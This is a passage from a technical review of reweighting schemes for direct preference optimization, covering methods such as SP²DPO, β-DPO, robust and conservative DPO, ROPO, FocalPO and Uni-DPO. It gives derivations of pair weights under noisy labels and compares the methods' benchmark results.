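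He et al. describe a larger β as stronger enforcement of the label and a smaller one as "tighter anchoring to the reference distribution". The second description is backwards, because β is the coefficient of the KL penalty and a smaller β weakens that penalty. In their appendix, they derive the optimal policy with the factor exp(r/β), and they note in a footnote that the reference model can effectively be ignored as β approaches 0.

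After He and colleagues removed duplicates, each prompt had only one pair. The RLHF derivation treats each prompt separately, so SP²DPO still corresponds to an RLHF objective, but with a different KL penalty for each prompt. The penalty is largest where the judges rated the gap as largest and most certain, as on the vulture prompt.

However, raters also tend to agree more on pairs with a large judged gap (size × confidence), which raises the fitted ρ. Suppose the true reward difference is four times the judged gap. As the judged gap rises from 0.1 to 1, the fitted ρ rises from 4 to 40 with a constant β of 0.1, but only from 7.0 to 13.3 under SP²DPO. SP²DPO still moves the clearer pair further, but less than twice as far, rather than ten times as far.

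UltraFeedback's single labels never balance, so in practice the outcome depends on when training stops. With plain gradient descent and a constant d, the log-ratio difference after time t satisfies

e^(βρ) + βρ − 1 = β²t

This gives the following values of ρ:

| Training time t | β = 0.03 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1.7 | 5 | 7.4 |
| 839 | 11.5 | 20 | 14.3 |
| 40,843 | 118 | 60 | 27 |

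He and colleagues interpret a larger β as stronger enforcement, which is accurate for a short run. In a long run, the pairs with a smaller β, which they mean to enforce weakly, move furthest. Pairs that share parameters interfere with each other, so real runs will not follow these numbers exactly.

### Results on four models

He and colleagues trained four instruction-tuned models. They compared SP²DPO with ordinary DPO at the best of three β values (0.1, 0.3 and 0.5), and with a control that drew each pair's β at random between 0.03 and 0.3. The table gives length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.

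| Model | Before training | Random β | DPO, best β | SP²DPO, all judges | SP²DPO, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4.8 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 39.0 | 39.4 | 41.1 | 41.0 | 42.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 13.7 | – | 32.6 | – | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.7 | 32.0 | 34.8 | 34.2 | 34.2 |

The best version of SP²DPO beat DPO on two of the four models, by 0.1 points on Qwen and 1.1 on Gemma. It lost by 1.3 points on Mistral and 0.6 on Llama. Even this mixed result overstates SP²DPO's performance relative to DPO, because He and colleagues chose the best version for each model by its score on the same benchmark. They chose from nine combinations of judge and instructions, plus the ensembles, but from only three settings of DPO. The version that uses all three judges and all three sets of instructions involves no such selection. It scored slightly below DPO on each of the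 three models for which they report it.

More encouragingly, SP²DPO with all judges beat the random control by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.2 points, which suggests that it matters which pairs get the larger β. However, the control used a single random seed, and its uniformly drawn β values may have a different average from the judges' values. Shuffling the judges' values among the pairs would have isolated the effect of matching β to the gap. The DPO baseline also included no β below 0.1, whereas SP²DPO can use values as low as 0.03.

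### β-DPO: the same direction, read the other way

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, also raise β when the gap is larger, but they regard a larger β as more cautious. Their gap is the policy's own margin, M = β₀ρ, where β₀ is the usual constant. The version for single pairs is

β_i = [ 1 + a(M_i − M₀) ] β₀

Here M₀ is a running average of the margins and a is a constant between 0 and 1. Unlike in SP²DPO, β changes as the policy learns.

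Their reading is right about the final move but only partly right about the steps. The derivative of the coefficient βσ(−βρ) with respect to β is

σ(−u) [ 1 − uσ(u) ]

This is positive as long as u is below 1.28. For a pair with a margin of 1, raising β therefore strengthens the push until β reaches 1.28 and weakens it after that.

Experiments on two datasets motivated the rule. The "low gap" set was Anthropic's dialogue data. For the "high gap" set, Wu and colleagues kept the chosen responses but replaced the rejected ones with output from a fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B model. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate of Pythia 1.4B from 42% to 33% when it was trained on the low-gap data. On the high-gap data, a larger β tended to help. Wu and colleagues suggest that a small β leads to overfitting on pairs that are easy to tell apart. This explanation fits the objection behind IPO, since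 a larger β limits how far the policy moves on such pairs.

Wu and colleagues call low-gap pairs high-quality and informative, whereas Chang and colleagues regard near ties as noisy. The two views concern different gaps. A policy can have a small margin on a pair whose responses differ greatly in quality if it has not yet learned the difference.

Setting β separately for each pair did worse than DPO when Wu and colleagues mixed the two datasets in different proportions. With 10% high-gap pairs, the win rate was 50.2% for DPO, 49.2% with a β for each pair and 57.7% with a β for each batch, based on the batch's average margin. With 40% high-gap pairs, the win rates were 29.2%, 16.8% and 34.9%, respectively. They attribute the poor results for individual pairs to outliers, which receive extreme values of β. With a = 0.5, β₀ = 0.1 and M₀ = 0, the formula gives β = −0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 for the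 four test margins. The negative value reverses the step, so unless the code imposes a floor, training pushes a badly misranked pair further from its label. SP²DPO avoids this problem because its β values are fixed in advance and stay between 0.03 and 0.3.

The batch version changes β much less. If the margins had a standard deviation of 1, the average over a random batch of 64 would typically vary by only 0.125, which would change β by about 12% even with a = 1. Such a rule can hardly match β to individual gaps. Yet on the dialogue data it raised Pythia 2.8B's win rate from 51.5% to 55.2%. Adding a filter that tends to drop pairs with unusual margins raised it to 57.1%. On AlpacaEval 2, the full method improved on DPO by 2.9 points for Llama 3 8B and 2.6 for Mistral 7B. These gains support the method as a whole, but the reason for them remains unclear.

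### Gap weights and policy gradients

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, examine what a gap weight has in common with reinforcement learning. They train networks on routing and packing problems, such as choosing which stops to visit within a travel budget. A program can compute the exact reward of every solution, so the gap is known. Their loss uses log-probabilities without a reference model and has the outside multiplier

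w = 1 + λ Δr / (average Δr in the batch)

where Δr is the difference in reward and λ sets the strength of the weighting. *APO2CS* (2026), another method for such problems, also makes the gradient weight depend on both the quality gap and the current error in the predicted preference.

Zhang and colleagues use two pairs to show why a multiplier is needed. In the first, the rewards differ by 10 and the policy assigns the two solutions almost equal probability. In the second, the rewards differ by only 0.01, but the worse solution's log-probability is 50 higher. With β = 0.05, the sigmoid weights are 0.50 and 0.92, so without the multiplier, the second pair gets almost twice the weight of the first even though its solutions barely differ in quality.

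A policy-gradient method raises the expected reward directly, by following

∇E[r(y)] = E[ r(y) ∇log π(y) ]

To compare this with a preference loss, Zhang and colleagues draw two independent solutions from the policy. Let Δr be the difference between their rewards and d the difference between their log-probability gradients. The product Δr·d expands into four terms. The two that combine one solution's reward with the other's gradient average to zero, because ∇log π has mean zero under the policy. This leaves

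∇E[r(y)] = ½ E[ Δr d ]

Swapping the two solutions changes the sign of both factors and leaves the product unchanged. One can therefore drop the ½ and count only the draws in which the first solution is better. Each such pair then has the coefficient Δr, compared with βwσ(−u) in the weighted preference loss. If the length of d never exceeds G, the two gradients differ by at most

G · E| Δr − βwσ(−u) |

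A multiplier that grows with Δr can reduce this difference. At the start of training, GapPO's coefficient is β|δ|/2, which is proportional to the gap, and SP²DPO's is β_i/2, which rises linearly with the judged gap. Later, the sigmoid shrinks the coefficients of well-fitted pairs, while the policy gradient's coefficients stay at Δr. Zhang and colleagues present the bound as motivation and do not claim that it guarantees higher reward or convergence. The bound also assumes that the pairs come from the current policy, which is not true of a fixed preference dataset.

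The experiments use a loss that adds a term for the opposite preference, with a multiplier of 1. The original preference keeps its multiplier w, so the fitted margin becomes ln w. For a pair with an average gap and λ = 0.5, the margin is ln 1.5 = 0.41, which is what an unweighted loss would fit if 60% of raters preferred the better solution.

On the problem of choosing stops, networks trained with 100 possible stops collected average rewards of 33.26 without gap weights and 33.29 with them. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same networks to problems with 500 stops, the rewards were 35.7 without the weights and 74.9 with them, while a policy-gradient method reached 65.1. The gap weights brought no improvement on another routing problem of that size, which had random prizes. The added term for the opposite preference may account for part of the gain on the first problem.

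RLHF also has a KL penalty, which changes the comparison for language models. Repeating the derivation with r − β log(π/π_ref) in place of r gives each pair the coefficient Δr − u, a straight line like IPO's that reaches zero when the margin equals the true reward difference. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO's average push on a pair is

p σ(−u) − (1 − p) σ(u) = σ(Δr) − σ(u)

This also reaches zero at u = Δr and is close to (Δr − u)/4 when Δr and u are both small. The average gradient therefore already depends on the size of the gap, through how often raters disagree.

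Whether a gap multiplier helps therefore depends on where the labels come from. If the score gaps of 3.6 and 0.3 in GapPO's two example pairs are treated as reward differences, the policy gradient at the start of training pushes 12 times as hard on the clear win. If the labels always favour the higher-scoring response, DPO pushes equally on both pairs, and GapPO's multiplier restores the ratio of 12. If the labels come from raters who disagree as Bradley-Terry predicts, DPO's average push is already 6.4 times as strong on the clear win, and GapPO's multiplier double-counts the gap, raising the ratio to 76.

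## Conservative and robust DPO: weights for mislabelled pairs

When raters disagree as Bradley-Terry predicts, the dissenting labels help DPO estimate the size of the quality gap, but wrong labels do not. Raters mislabel pairs by mistake, and *RE-PO* (2026) also lists inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise and careless or hostile feedback as causes. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that found noise in 20 to 40% of preference labels, from both human and model raters.

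### How wrong labels affect DPO

DPO weights a mislabelled pair as heavily as a hard one. Suppose a dataset contains many similar pairs in which one kind of response is always better, but 10% of the labels are reversed. The fitted margin is then ln 9 ≈ 2.2, which gives each correctly labelled pair a weight of 0.1 and each mislabelled pair a weight of 0.9. The mislabelled pairs therefore supply half of the total weight.

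More generally, let p\* be the share of raters who truly prefer response A, and let ε be the noise rate, the probability that a label is the wrong way round. The share of labels that favour A is then

p = (1 − ε) p\* + ε (1 − p\*)

DPO fits p instead of p\*. If p\* = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, then p = 0.86, and the fitted margin falls from 2.94 to 1.82. Random flips pull every margin towards zero, but they never reverse the majority preference as long as ε is below one half.

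This calculation assumes many labels for each pair, or many similar pairs. With a single label per pair, a flexible network can also memorise individual wrong labels. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a 10% increase in noise lowered DPO's win rate by as much as 30%.

Wrong labels are also hard to find by looking for pairs with a high loss. Liang and colleagues consider two pairs, one labelled correctly and one mislabelled. In each, 60% of raters prefer the better response, and the noise rate is 30%. The mislabelled pair is certain to have the higher loss only if the policy's predicted probabilities are within 4 percentage points of DPO's optimum, which is unlikely in the middle of training.

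### Conservative DPO

Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's authors, proposed conservative DPO in a 2023 note. It uses label smoothing, which replaces each definite label with a probability of 1 − ε that the label is right:

ℓ = −(1 − ε) log σ(u) − ε log σ(−u)

Since −log σ(−u) = −log σ(u) + u, this simplifies to

ℓ = −log σ(u) + εu

Conservative DPO therefore adds a small linear penalty on the margin, and its weight is

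g(u) = σ(−u) − ε

The weight reaches zero at u = ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.20 for ε = 0.1, and is negative beyond that. As with IPO, a pair with a single label therefore has a finite target, which also limits how closely the policy can fit a wrong label.

However, conservative DPO adds to the effect of noise on the fitted preference rather than undoing it. If a share p of the labels favours A, the method fits a probability of (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) for A. Label noise changes the true preference by the same formula, so the method shrinks a preference that noise has already shrunk. With ε = 0.1 and 75% of the labels in favour of A, it fits 70%.

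### Robust DPO

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, look for a loss that equals the clean DPO loss on average over the random flips. Write ℓ(u) = −log σ(u) for the DPO loss and f(u) for the new one. If the correct label gives a margin of u, the recorded label gives u with probability 1 − ε and −u with probability ε. The new loss must therefore satisfy

(1 − ε) f(u) + ε f(−u) = ℓ(u)

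(1 − ε) f(−u) + ε f(u) = ℓ(−u)

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, and then subtracting, eliminates f(−u):

f(u) = [ (1 − ε) ℓ(u) − ε ℓ(−u) ] / (1 − 2ε)

The identity ℓ(−u) = ℓ(u) + u simplifies this to

f(u) = −log σ(u) − εu/(1 − 2ε)

so the weight is

g(u) = σ(−u) + ε/(1 − 2ε)

Conservative DPO lowers DPO's weight curve by a constant, and robust DPO raises it by a constant. The table compares them at ε = 0.1. The last row shows another method, which includes the known noise rate in the likelihood and minimises −log[(1 − ε)σ(u) + εσ(−u)].

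| Method | u = −4 | u = 0 | u = 2 | u = 6 | Fitted probability, p = 0.75 | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.882 | 0.400 | 0.019 | −0.098 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Robust DPO | 1.107 | 0.625 | 0.244 | 0.127 | 0.8125 | 1.47 |
| Noisy likelihood | 0.124 | 0.400 | 0.104 | 0.002 | 0.8125 | 1.47 |

Neither conservative nor robust DPO identifies suspicious labels. Conservative DPO increases the relative influence of pairs with such labels. Under it, a pair at margin −4 counts 46 times as much as a pair at margin 2, compared with 8 times under DPO and 4.5 times under robust DPO. Robust DPO keeps more weight on the pairs that the policy already fits, most of which have correct labels, so that these pairs can outweigh the mislabelled ones.

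Robust DPO's fitted probability is

σ(u) = (p − ε)/(1 − 2ε)

This exactly inverts the noise formula. If 81.25% of raters truly prefer A and 10% of labels are flipped, 75% of the labels favour A, and robust DPO recovers the 81.25%. But once p reaches 1 − ε, the formula gives a probability of 1, and no finite margin solves the equation. A pair with a single label has p = 1, which is past this limit. Its weight never drops below ε/(1 − 2ε), and its loss falls without bound as the margin grows. In the same idealised calculation, the margin reaches 6 after 32 units of training time at ε = 0.1, compared with 408 under DPO.

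The noisy likelihood also recovers 81.25%. Chowdhury and colleagues reject it because it is a biased estimate of the clean loss, but with unlimited data this bias doesn't move the minimum. The noisy likelihood's weight peaks at 0.5 at a margin of −1.10 and falls for pairs that the policy contradicts more strongly. This makes the loss non-convex, so a policy that starts out wrong about a pair may stay wrong.

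The choice between conservative and robust DPO depends on how the network learns. If it averages over many similar pairs, wrong labels mostly shrink the margins, and robust DPO corrects for this. If it memorises individual labels, robust DPO makes it memorise wrong ones faster, while conservative DPO limits this. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that robust DPO pushes harder in the wrong direction on a flipped pair, and they rely on flipped pairs being the minority.

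### The error bound and experiments for robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound for log-linear policies, in which d features of a response determine its log-probability linearly, apart from the normalising constant. With n labels, the error in the policy's parameters is at most of order

1/(1 − 2ε) · √(d/n)

The loss in average reward is of the same order if the starting model's responses vary enough in every feature. To reach a given accuracy, robust DPO therefore needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as DPO with clean data. This factor is 1.6 when the noise rate ε is 10% and 25 when it is 40%.

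The extra labels compensate for a noisier loss. The unbiased estimate has variance ε(1 − ε)u²/(1 − 2ε)², which is 0.14u² at 10% noise and 6u² at 40%. The proof assumes that ε is known, that flips are random and that the parameters are bounded. Bounded parameters keep every margin finite, which rules out the runaway growth described above. For neural networks, the error bound has another term that does not vanish with more data.

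In their main experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They used a sentiment classifier as the true reward and flipped 40% of the labels on 10,000 training pairs. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. On the same flipped labels, DPO reached 0.88, SLiC 0.90, conservative DPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. In RLHF, using the same correction to make the reward model's loss unbiased raised the final policy's reward from 0.78 to 0.94.

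This experiment tests the weights at an extreme noise rate, ε = 0.4. Robust DPO's weight is then σ(−u) + 2, which lies between 2 and 3 at every margin, so the method is close to the constant-weight baseline that produced degenerate text for Rafailov and colleagues on harder tasks. Conservative DPO's weight starts at only 0.1 and reaches zero at a margin of 0.41, so it hardly changes the policy. If the error bound accurately reflects the effect of noise, the 10,000 noisy labels were about as useful as 400 clean ones, which may be enough for such a simple task.

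Anthropic's dialogue data give a more realistic test because their noise rate is unknown. Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values of ε for robust DPO and chose 0.1. They measured how much each method improved on the starting model's win rate against the chosen responses in the dataset. For Llama 2 7B, the improvement was 51.2% with robust DPO, 45.8% with DPO and 39.2% with conservative DPO. For GPT-2 Large, the figures were 24.3%, 22.2% and 18.3%. Conservative DPO used the same ε without separate tuning, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

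### ROPO: reducing the weight of contradicted labels

Liang and colleagues want less weight on pairs whose labels the policy strongly contradicts. (Other schemes reduce these weights because the pairs are hard, not because the labels may be wrong.) ROPO's weight is

g(u) = 4α/(1 + α)² · σ(−u) · (1 + ασ(u))

where α ≥ 1 sets how sharply the weight falls, and the first factor keeps its maximum at 1. With α = 3, the weights at the four test margins are 0.776, 0.938, 0.326 and 0.007. A pair at margin −4 now counts for less than a new pair.

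Apart from the constant factor, the loss behind this weight is −log σ(u) + ασ(−u). The added term tolerates random flips because σ(u) and σ(−u) sum to 1. Its average over the flips is

(1 − ε) σ(−u) + ε σ(u) = ε + (1 − 2ε) σ(−u)

Label flips rescale this term but do not move its minimum. On its own, the term would push the margin towards infinity whenever most labels favour one response. Combined with the DPO loss, it gives a fitted margin of 2.12 for p = 0.75 and α = 3, well above the 1.47 that would correct for 10% label noise.

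ROPO alternates between training with this loss and discarding the pairs with the highest losses. It also samples new responses to make up for the discarded data. With 40% of the labels flipped, its win rate fell by at most 4% in experiments with Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. These experiments used the whole procedure, so the result can't be attributed to the weight alone.

### PACMR-DPO: learning the multiplier

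Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, learn an outside multiplier for each pair. They first work out what the multiplier would have to do. If labels that favour response A get a multiplier of g₊ and labels that favour B get g₋, the fitted margin is

u = ln( p/(1 − p) ) + ln( g₊/g₋ )

To recover the clean preference p\*, the second term must equal the clean log-odds minus the noisy log-odds. When the noisy preference p is 0.75 and p\* is 0.8125, the multiplier for labels that favour A must be 1.44 times the multiplier for labels that favour B.

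In practice p\* is unknown, so PACMR-DPO estimates the clean log-odds with the policy's current margin. The multiplier is σ(au + b). A small network computes a and b for each pair from the pair's margin and the sum of its two implicit rewards. When a is positive, the multiplier rises with the margin, which counteracts DPO's weight.

Clean labels for training the small network are expensive, so Qu and colleagues translate prompts from English into Chinese and back. Where the policy assigns at least 60% probability to one response being better, they train the network to choose multipliers that lead the policy to favour the same response on the back-translated prompt. To save memory, they estimate the gradient for this training by evaluating the training losses at two slightly shifted settings of the policy's parameters. Because the signal measures only consistency, it cannot detect a mistake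 that the policy makes on both versions of a prompt.

They also tested a fixed multiplier, σ(u), which needs no extra network. Together with DPO's weight it gives

g(u) = σ(u) σ(−u)

or 0.018, 0.250, 0.105 and 0.002 at the four test margins. This is the weight of ROPO's added term alone, so it has no finite fitted margin unless p is exactly one half.

Qu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B for one pass on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogue data, with 20, 30 or 40% of the labels flipped. GPT-5.1 compared each method's responses to 800 prompts with those of standard DPO. The table gives the win score, which is 1 plus the share of wins minus the share of losses. A score of 1 means no difference from DPO. For the last column, the multiplier network was trained on a small set of clean labels.

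| Task and noise rate | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | Fixed σ(u) | PACMR-DPO | Trained on clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 20% | 0.78 | 1.33 | 1.44 | 1.48 | 1.41 |
| Summaries, 30% | 0.76 | 1.41 | 1.53 | 1.53 | 1.52 |
| Summaries, 40% | 0.85 | 1.41 | 1.37 | 1.50 | 1.53 |
| Dialogue, 20% | 0.79 | 1.25 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 1.41 |
| Dialogue, 30% | 0.79 | 1.33 | 1.49 | 1.61 | 1.59 |
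| Dialogue, 40% | 0.91 | 1.22 | 1.20 | 1.24 | 1.23 |

Robust DPO again does better than DPO, and conservative DPO does worse. The learned multiplier has a clear advantage over the fixed one in only two of the six settings, summaries at 40% noise and dialogue at 30%. In two others, the fixed multiplier is ahead by less than 0.01. With 800 prompts, each score has a standard error of up to 0.035, so the differences in all four other settings are too small to show which multiplier is better. Much of the gain over robust DPO therefore seems to come from giving contradicted pairs less weight, which a fixed formula can also do.

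The learned multipliers separate correct labels from flipped ones, but less well as noise increases. On summaries with 20% noise, the average multiplier was 0.72 for correct labels and 0.33 for flipped ones. On dialogue with 40% noise, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, and all the noise-correcting methods except conservative DPO scored about the same.

### Reliability-Weighted DPO

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the noisy likelihood but replace the common noise rate with a reliability w for each pair. The probability of the recorded label becomes

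wσ(u) + (1 − w)σ(−u)

and differentiating minus its logarithm gives the pair weight

g(u) = (2w − 1) σ(u)σ(−u) / [ wσ(u) + (1 − w)σ(−u) ]

At w = 1 this is DPO's weight, and at w = 1/2 the pair has no effect. At w = 0 the weight is −σ(u), which is what DPO would apply with the two responses swapped.

If w were unconstrained for every pair, the model could discount any label by lowering its w, so Luo and colleagues add a penalty on −log w. The penalty rises steeply at first, which keeps w at exactly 1 unless the policy clearly contradicts the label. It then levels off, so the penalty for completely reversing a label is finite. Training starts with ordinary DPO, then alternates between updating the reliabilities w with a simple formula and updating the policy.

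The first update lowers w only for pairs whose margin is more than c standard deviations below zero. The method uses a version of the standard deviation that outliers barely affect. In the language-model experiments, c was 0.85, so a pair four standard deviations below zero gets w = 0.58. If the standard deviation of the margins is 1, lowering w to 0.58 cuts the pair's weight from 0.982 to 0.007.

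Luo and colleagues also show that a single label reveals little about whether it was flipped. If a pair's true margin u is known and its label is as likely to be flipped as not, even the best possible test gets this wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|u|), which is 12% for a margin of 2. Identifying every flipped label among n pairs requires margins above roughly ln n. For 20,000 pairs that is 9.9, where about one rater in 20,000 would disagree with the majority.

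Luo and colleagues' main guarantee is for data in which the share of flipped labels stays fixed as the dataset grows. It says that the method recovers the direction of the true preferences and identifies the flipped labels on pairs with large enough margins. The proof requires that the margins depend linearly on a fixed number of features and grow faster than ln n, and that the initial DPO fit points in nearly the right direction. Random flips should leave that direction intact. Flips that depend on the content of the responses can turn the initial fit in the wrong direction even when they are a minority, and the method then stays near that wrong fit. Luo and colleagues note that the theorems do not cover their language-model settings.

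In simulations of the linear model with randomly flipped labels, the average relative error was 0.632 for DPO, 0.406 for robust DPO, 0.385 for the noisy likelihood and 0.381 for Reliability-Weighted DPO. Separate reliabilities thus added little to the noisy likelihood when labels were noisy. They helped more without flips, where the error was 0.178 for Reliability-Weighted DPO, 0.311 for the noisy likelihood and 0.445 for robust DPO.

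For the language-model test, Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model for two passes over 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs. The table gives win rates, in per cent, against DPO trained on the unflipped labels. Conservative and robust DPO received the true flip rate. PLC-DPO, another 2026 method, mixes each pair's loss with the loss for the reversed label, in proportions that depend on the margin.

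| Labels flipped | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | PLC-DPO | Reliability-Weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0 | – | – | 53.8 | 52.8 |
| 10% | 45.9 | 43.9 | 49.4 | 53.7 | 53.4 |
| 20% | 41.7 | 36.6 | 46.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| 30% | 34.5 | 29.9 | 40.0 | 54.0 | 55.1 |

Robust DPO recovers part of the performance that DPO loses to label noise, while conservative DPO performs even worse than DPO. Training makes only two passes over the data, which limits memorisation of individual labels, so this test favours robust DPO. Reliability-Weighted DPO maintains its win rate as the noise grows and beats DPO trained on clean labels at every noise level.

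It does so without detecting most of the wrong labels: it lowered the reliability of only 30 to 31% of the flipped pairs, and of 11 to 13% of the correctly labelled ones. PLC-DPO did equally well, although its corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than expected by chance. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels had been flipped. Errors in UltraFeedback's original labels could explain part of that gain, but reducing the influence of contradicted pairs may also help when their labels are right.

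## FocalPO and Uni-DPO: favouring easy or hard pairs

Even a correctly labelled pair can waste training effort, either because the policy has already learned it or because the policy cannot learn it. FocalPO and Uni-DPO both reweight such pairs using the same technique from computer vision, but FocalPO favours pairs that the policy already ranks correctly, while Uni-DPO favours pairs that it has not yet fitted. Each method outperformed DPO in its own paper's experiments.

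The tool is the focal loss, which researchers developed for object detection. Most regions of an image are empty background, and these easy examples can swamp the few difficult ones. The focal loss therefore multiplies the usual loss, −log p, by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability that the model gives to the right answer and γ ≥ 0 sets the strength. For a preference pair, p = σ(u), and differentiating the product gives the weight

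g(u) = (1 − p)^γ [ (1 − p) − γ p log p ]

At γ = 0 this is DPO's weight. A larger γ lowers the weight of well-fitted pairs.

### FocalPO

In *FocalPO*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) start from Chen and colleagues' finding that DPO rarely corrects misranked pairs, and conclude that training should give these pairs less weight. They first reversed the sign of the exponent in focal loss, which gives the factor (1 − p)^(−γ). This factor grows without limit as p approaches 1, and their gradients often became undefined, so they used p^γ instead.

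FocalPO describes p^γ as an approximation of the original factor, but the two factors change the weights of different pairs. With γ = 0.05, the original factor leaves the weight at margin −4 almost the same as DPO's, at 0.979, and raises the weight at margin 6 by about 28%. The replacement lowers the weight at −4 to 0.642 and leaves the weight at 6 almost unchanged. FocalPO therefore reduces the weight on misranked pairs without increasing it on easy ones.

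The loss is −p^γ log p. Since dp/du = p(1 − p), its derivative is

f′(u) = −[ γ p^(γ−1) p(1 − p) log p + p^γ (1 − p) ]

and the weight is

g(u) = p^γ (1 − p)(1 + γ log p)

The middle factor is DPO's weight. The other two are close to 1 for a well-fitted pair and shrink as p falls. The table compares the full weight with DPO's and with two weights that favour hard pairs. The last row leaves out Uni-DPO's quality factor and is for the case where the reference model gives both responses the same average log-probability per token.

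| Scheme | u = −4 | u = 0 | u = 2 | u = 6 | Weight at −4 ÷ weight at 2 | Fitted margin, 75% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 8.2 | 1.10 |
| FocalPO, γ = 0.05 | 0.642 | 0.466 | 0.118 | 0.002 | 5.5 | 1.22 |
| Focal loss, γ = 1 | 1.035 | 0.423 | 0.028 | 0.00001 | 38 | 0.62 |
| Uni-DPO, γ = 3 | 1.054 | 0.376 | 0.005 | 0.000000002 | 206 | 0.47 |

FocalPO fits a slightly higher margin than DPO because it gives less weight to labels that disagree with the majority. The two schemes that favour hard pairs give those labels more weight, which shrinks the margin for the majority's preference.

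With γ = 0.05, the value Liu and colleagues use throughout, FocalPO's weight peaks at a margin of about −2.2, although they describe the weight as a bell-shaped curve with its peak near zero. The weight at the peak is 0.71, or 1.5 times that of a new pair, and a misranked pair has more weight than a new one until its margin falls to about −6.9. The peak would be at zero if γ were about 0.42. At ordinary margins, FocalPO therefore still favours misranked pairs over correctly ranked ones, but less strongly than DPO does.

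Below a margin of −20, the factor 1 + γ log p is negative, so training pushes the pair further from its label. This is unlikely to matter in practice, because a margin of −20 corresponds to a log-ratio difference ρ of −2,000 at β = 0.01, the value Liu and colleagues used for Mistral.

They trained two models on versions of UltraFeedback. The AlpacaEval 2 columns give length-controlled win rates, and all figures are percentages.

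| Method | Llama 3 8B Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct, Arena-Hard | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.2 | 33.1 | 20.6 | 16.4 |
| SimPO | 53.7 | 33.8 | 21.5 | 17.0 |
| FocalPO | 54.7 | 34.6 | 22.5 | 17.1 |

FocalPO's lead over SimPO is small, and SimPO had the higher raw win rate on Mistral (21.4% against 20.1%). FocalPO's 6.5-point gain over DPO on Llama is harder to explain. For margins between −1 and 1, its weight is only 3 to 13% below DPO's, so a large effect would have to come from pairs with strongly negative margins. Liu and colleagues do not report how many such pairs they had.

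They also tested the opposite emphasis by training with the ordinary focal loss, which did worse than DPO. However, they used γ = 1 for that run and γ = 0.05 for FocalPO. FocalPO reduces the ratio between the weights at −4 and 2 by a third, while the focal loss with γ = 1 makes it more than four times as large (see table). A focal loss with γ of about 0.3 would have increased the ratio as strongly as FocalPO reduces it. The test therefore suggests that a strong emphasis on hard pairs does harm, but gives little evidence about a mild one.

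### Uni-DPO

Uni-DPO applies an even stronger emphasis, but combines it with a measure of data quality. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uni-DPO*, first circulated the method as Omni-DPO and later presented it at the ICLR 2026 conference. Its loss on a pair is

ℓ = −w_qual · w_perf · log σ(u) + λ · (likelihood term)

where u is DPO's margin with each response's log-ratio divided by its length. The quality factor depends on the scores S_w and S_l that a judge gave to the two responses:

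w_qual = σ( 0.7 (S_w − S_l) )

The performance factor depends on how well the policy separates the responses:

w_perf = [ 1 − σ(βs − τ) ]^γ

Here s is the difference in average log-probability per token, as in SimPO. The threshold τ is fixed, and γ = 3. The performance factor is therefore the cube of SimPO's pair weight with target margin τ.

Training differentiates this factor along with the rest of the loss. With a = βs − τ, the complete pair weight, apart from the likelihood term, is

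g = w_qual (1 − σ(a))^γ [ (1 − σ(u)) − γ σ(a) log σ(u) ]

Peng and colleagues first tried the focal factor with DPO's own margin, but the gradients had frequent large spikes. They attribute the spikes to the reference model, because the factor pushes the policy to widen the gap even on pairs that the reference model already separates well. Their stable version both replaces the reference model's gap with τ and adds length normalisation, so the comparison does not show which change removed the spikes.

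The likelihood term raises the probability of some chosen responses directly. It equals −log π_θ(y_w|x)/|y_w| if the policy gives the chosen response a lower probability than the reference model does and the response's score is at least a set threshold. Otherwise it is 0. For text data the threshold is 3.2, the median score of the chosen responses. The coefficient λ is 0.001 for general text and 0.2 for mathematics.

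The published pseudocode differs slightly. It uses the sign of the difference between the two log-probabilities, so it lowers the probability of a high-scoring response that has become more likely than under the reference model. This should hardly matter with λ = 0.001, but it could in the mathematics experiments if the actual code does the same.

The next table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard, in per cent. GPT-4o judged both benchmarks, so the scores are not comparable with FocalPO's.

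| Model | DPO, AlpacaEval 2 | SimPO, AlpacaEval 2 | Uni-DPO, AlpacaEval 2 | DPO, Arena-Hard | SimPO, Arena-Hard | Uni-DPO, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 15.5 | 19.4 | 23.8 | 15.9 | 23.4 | 23.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 43.7 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 32.6 | 33.8 | 37.3 |
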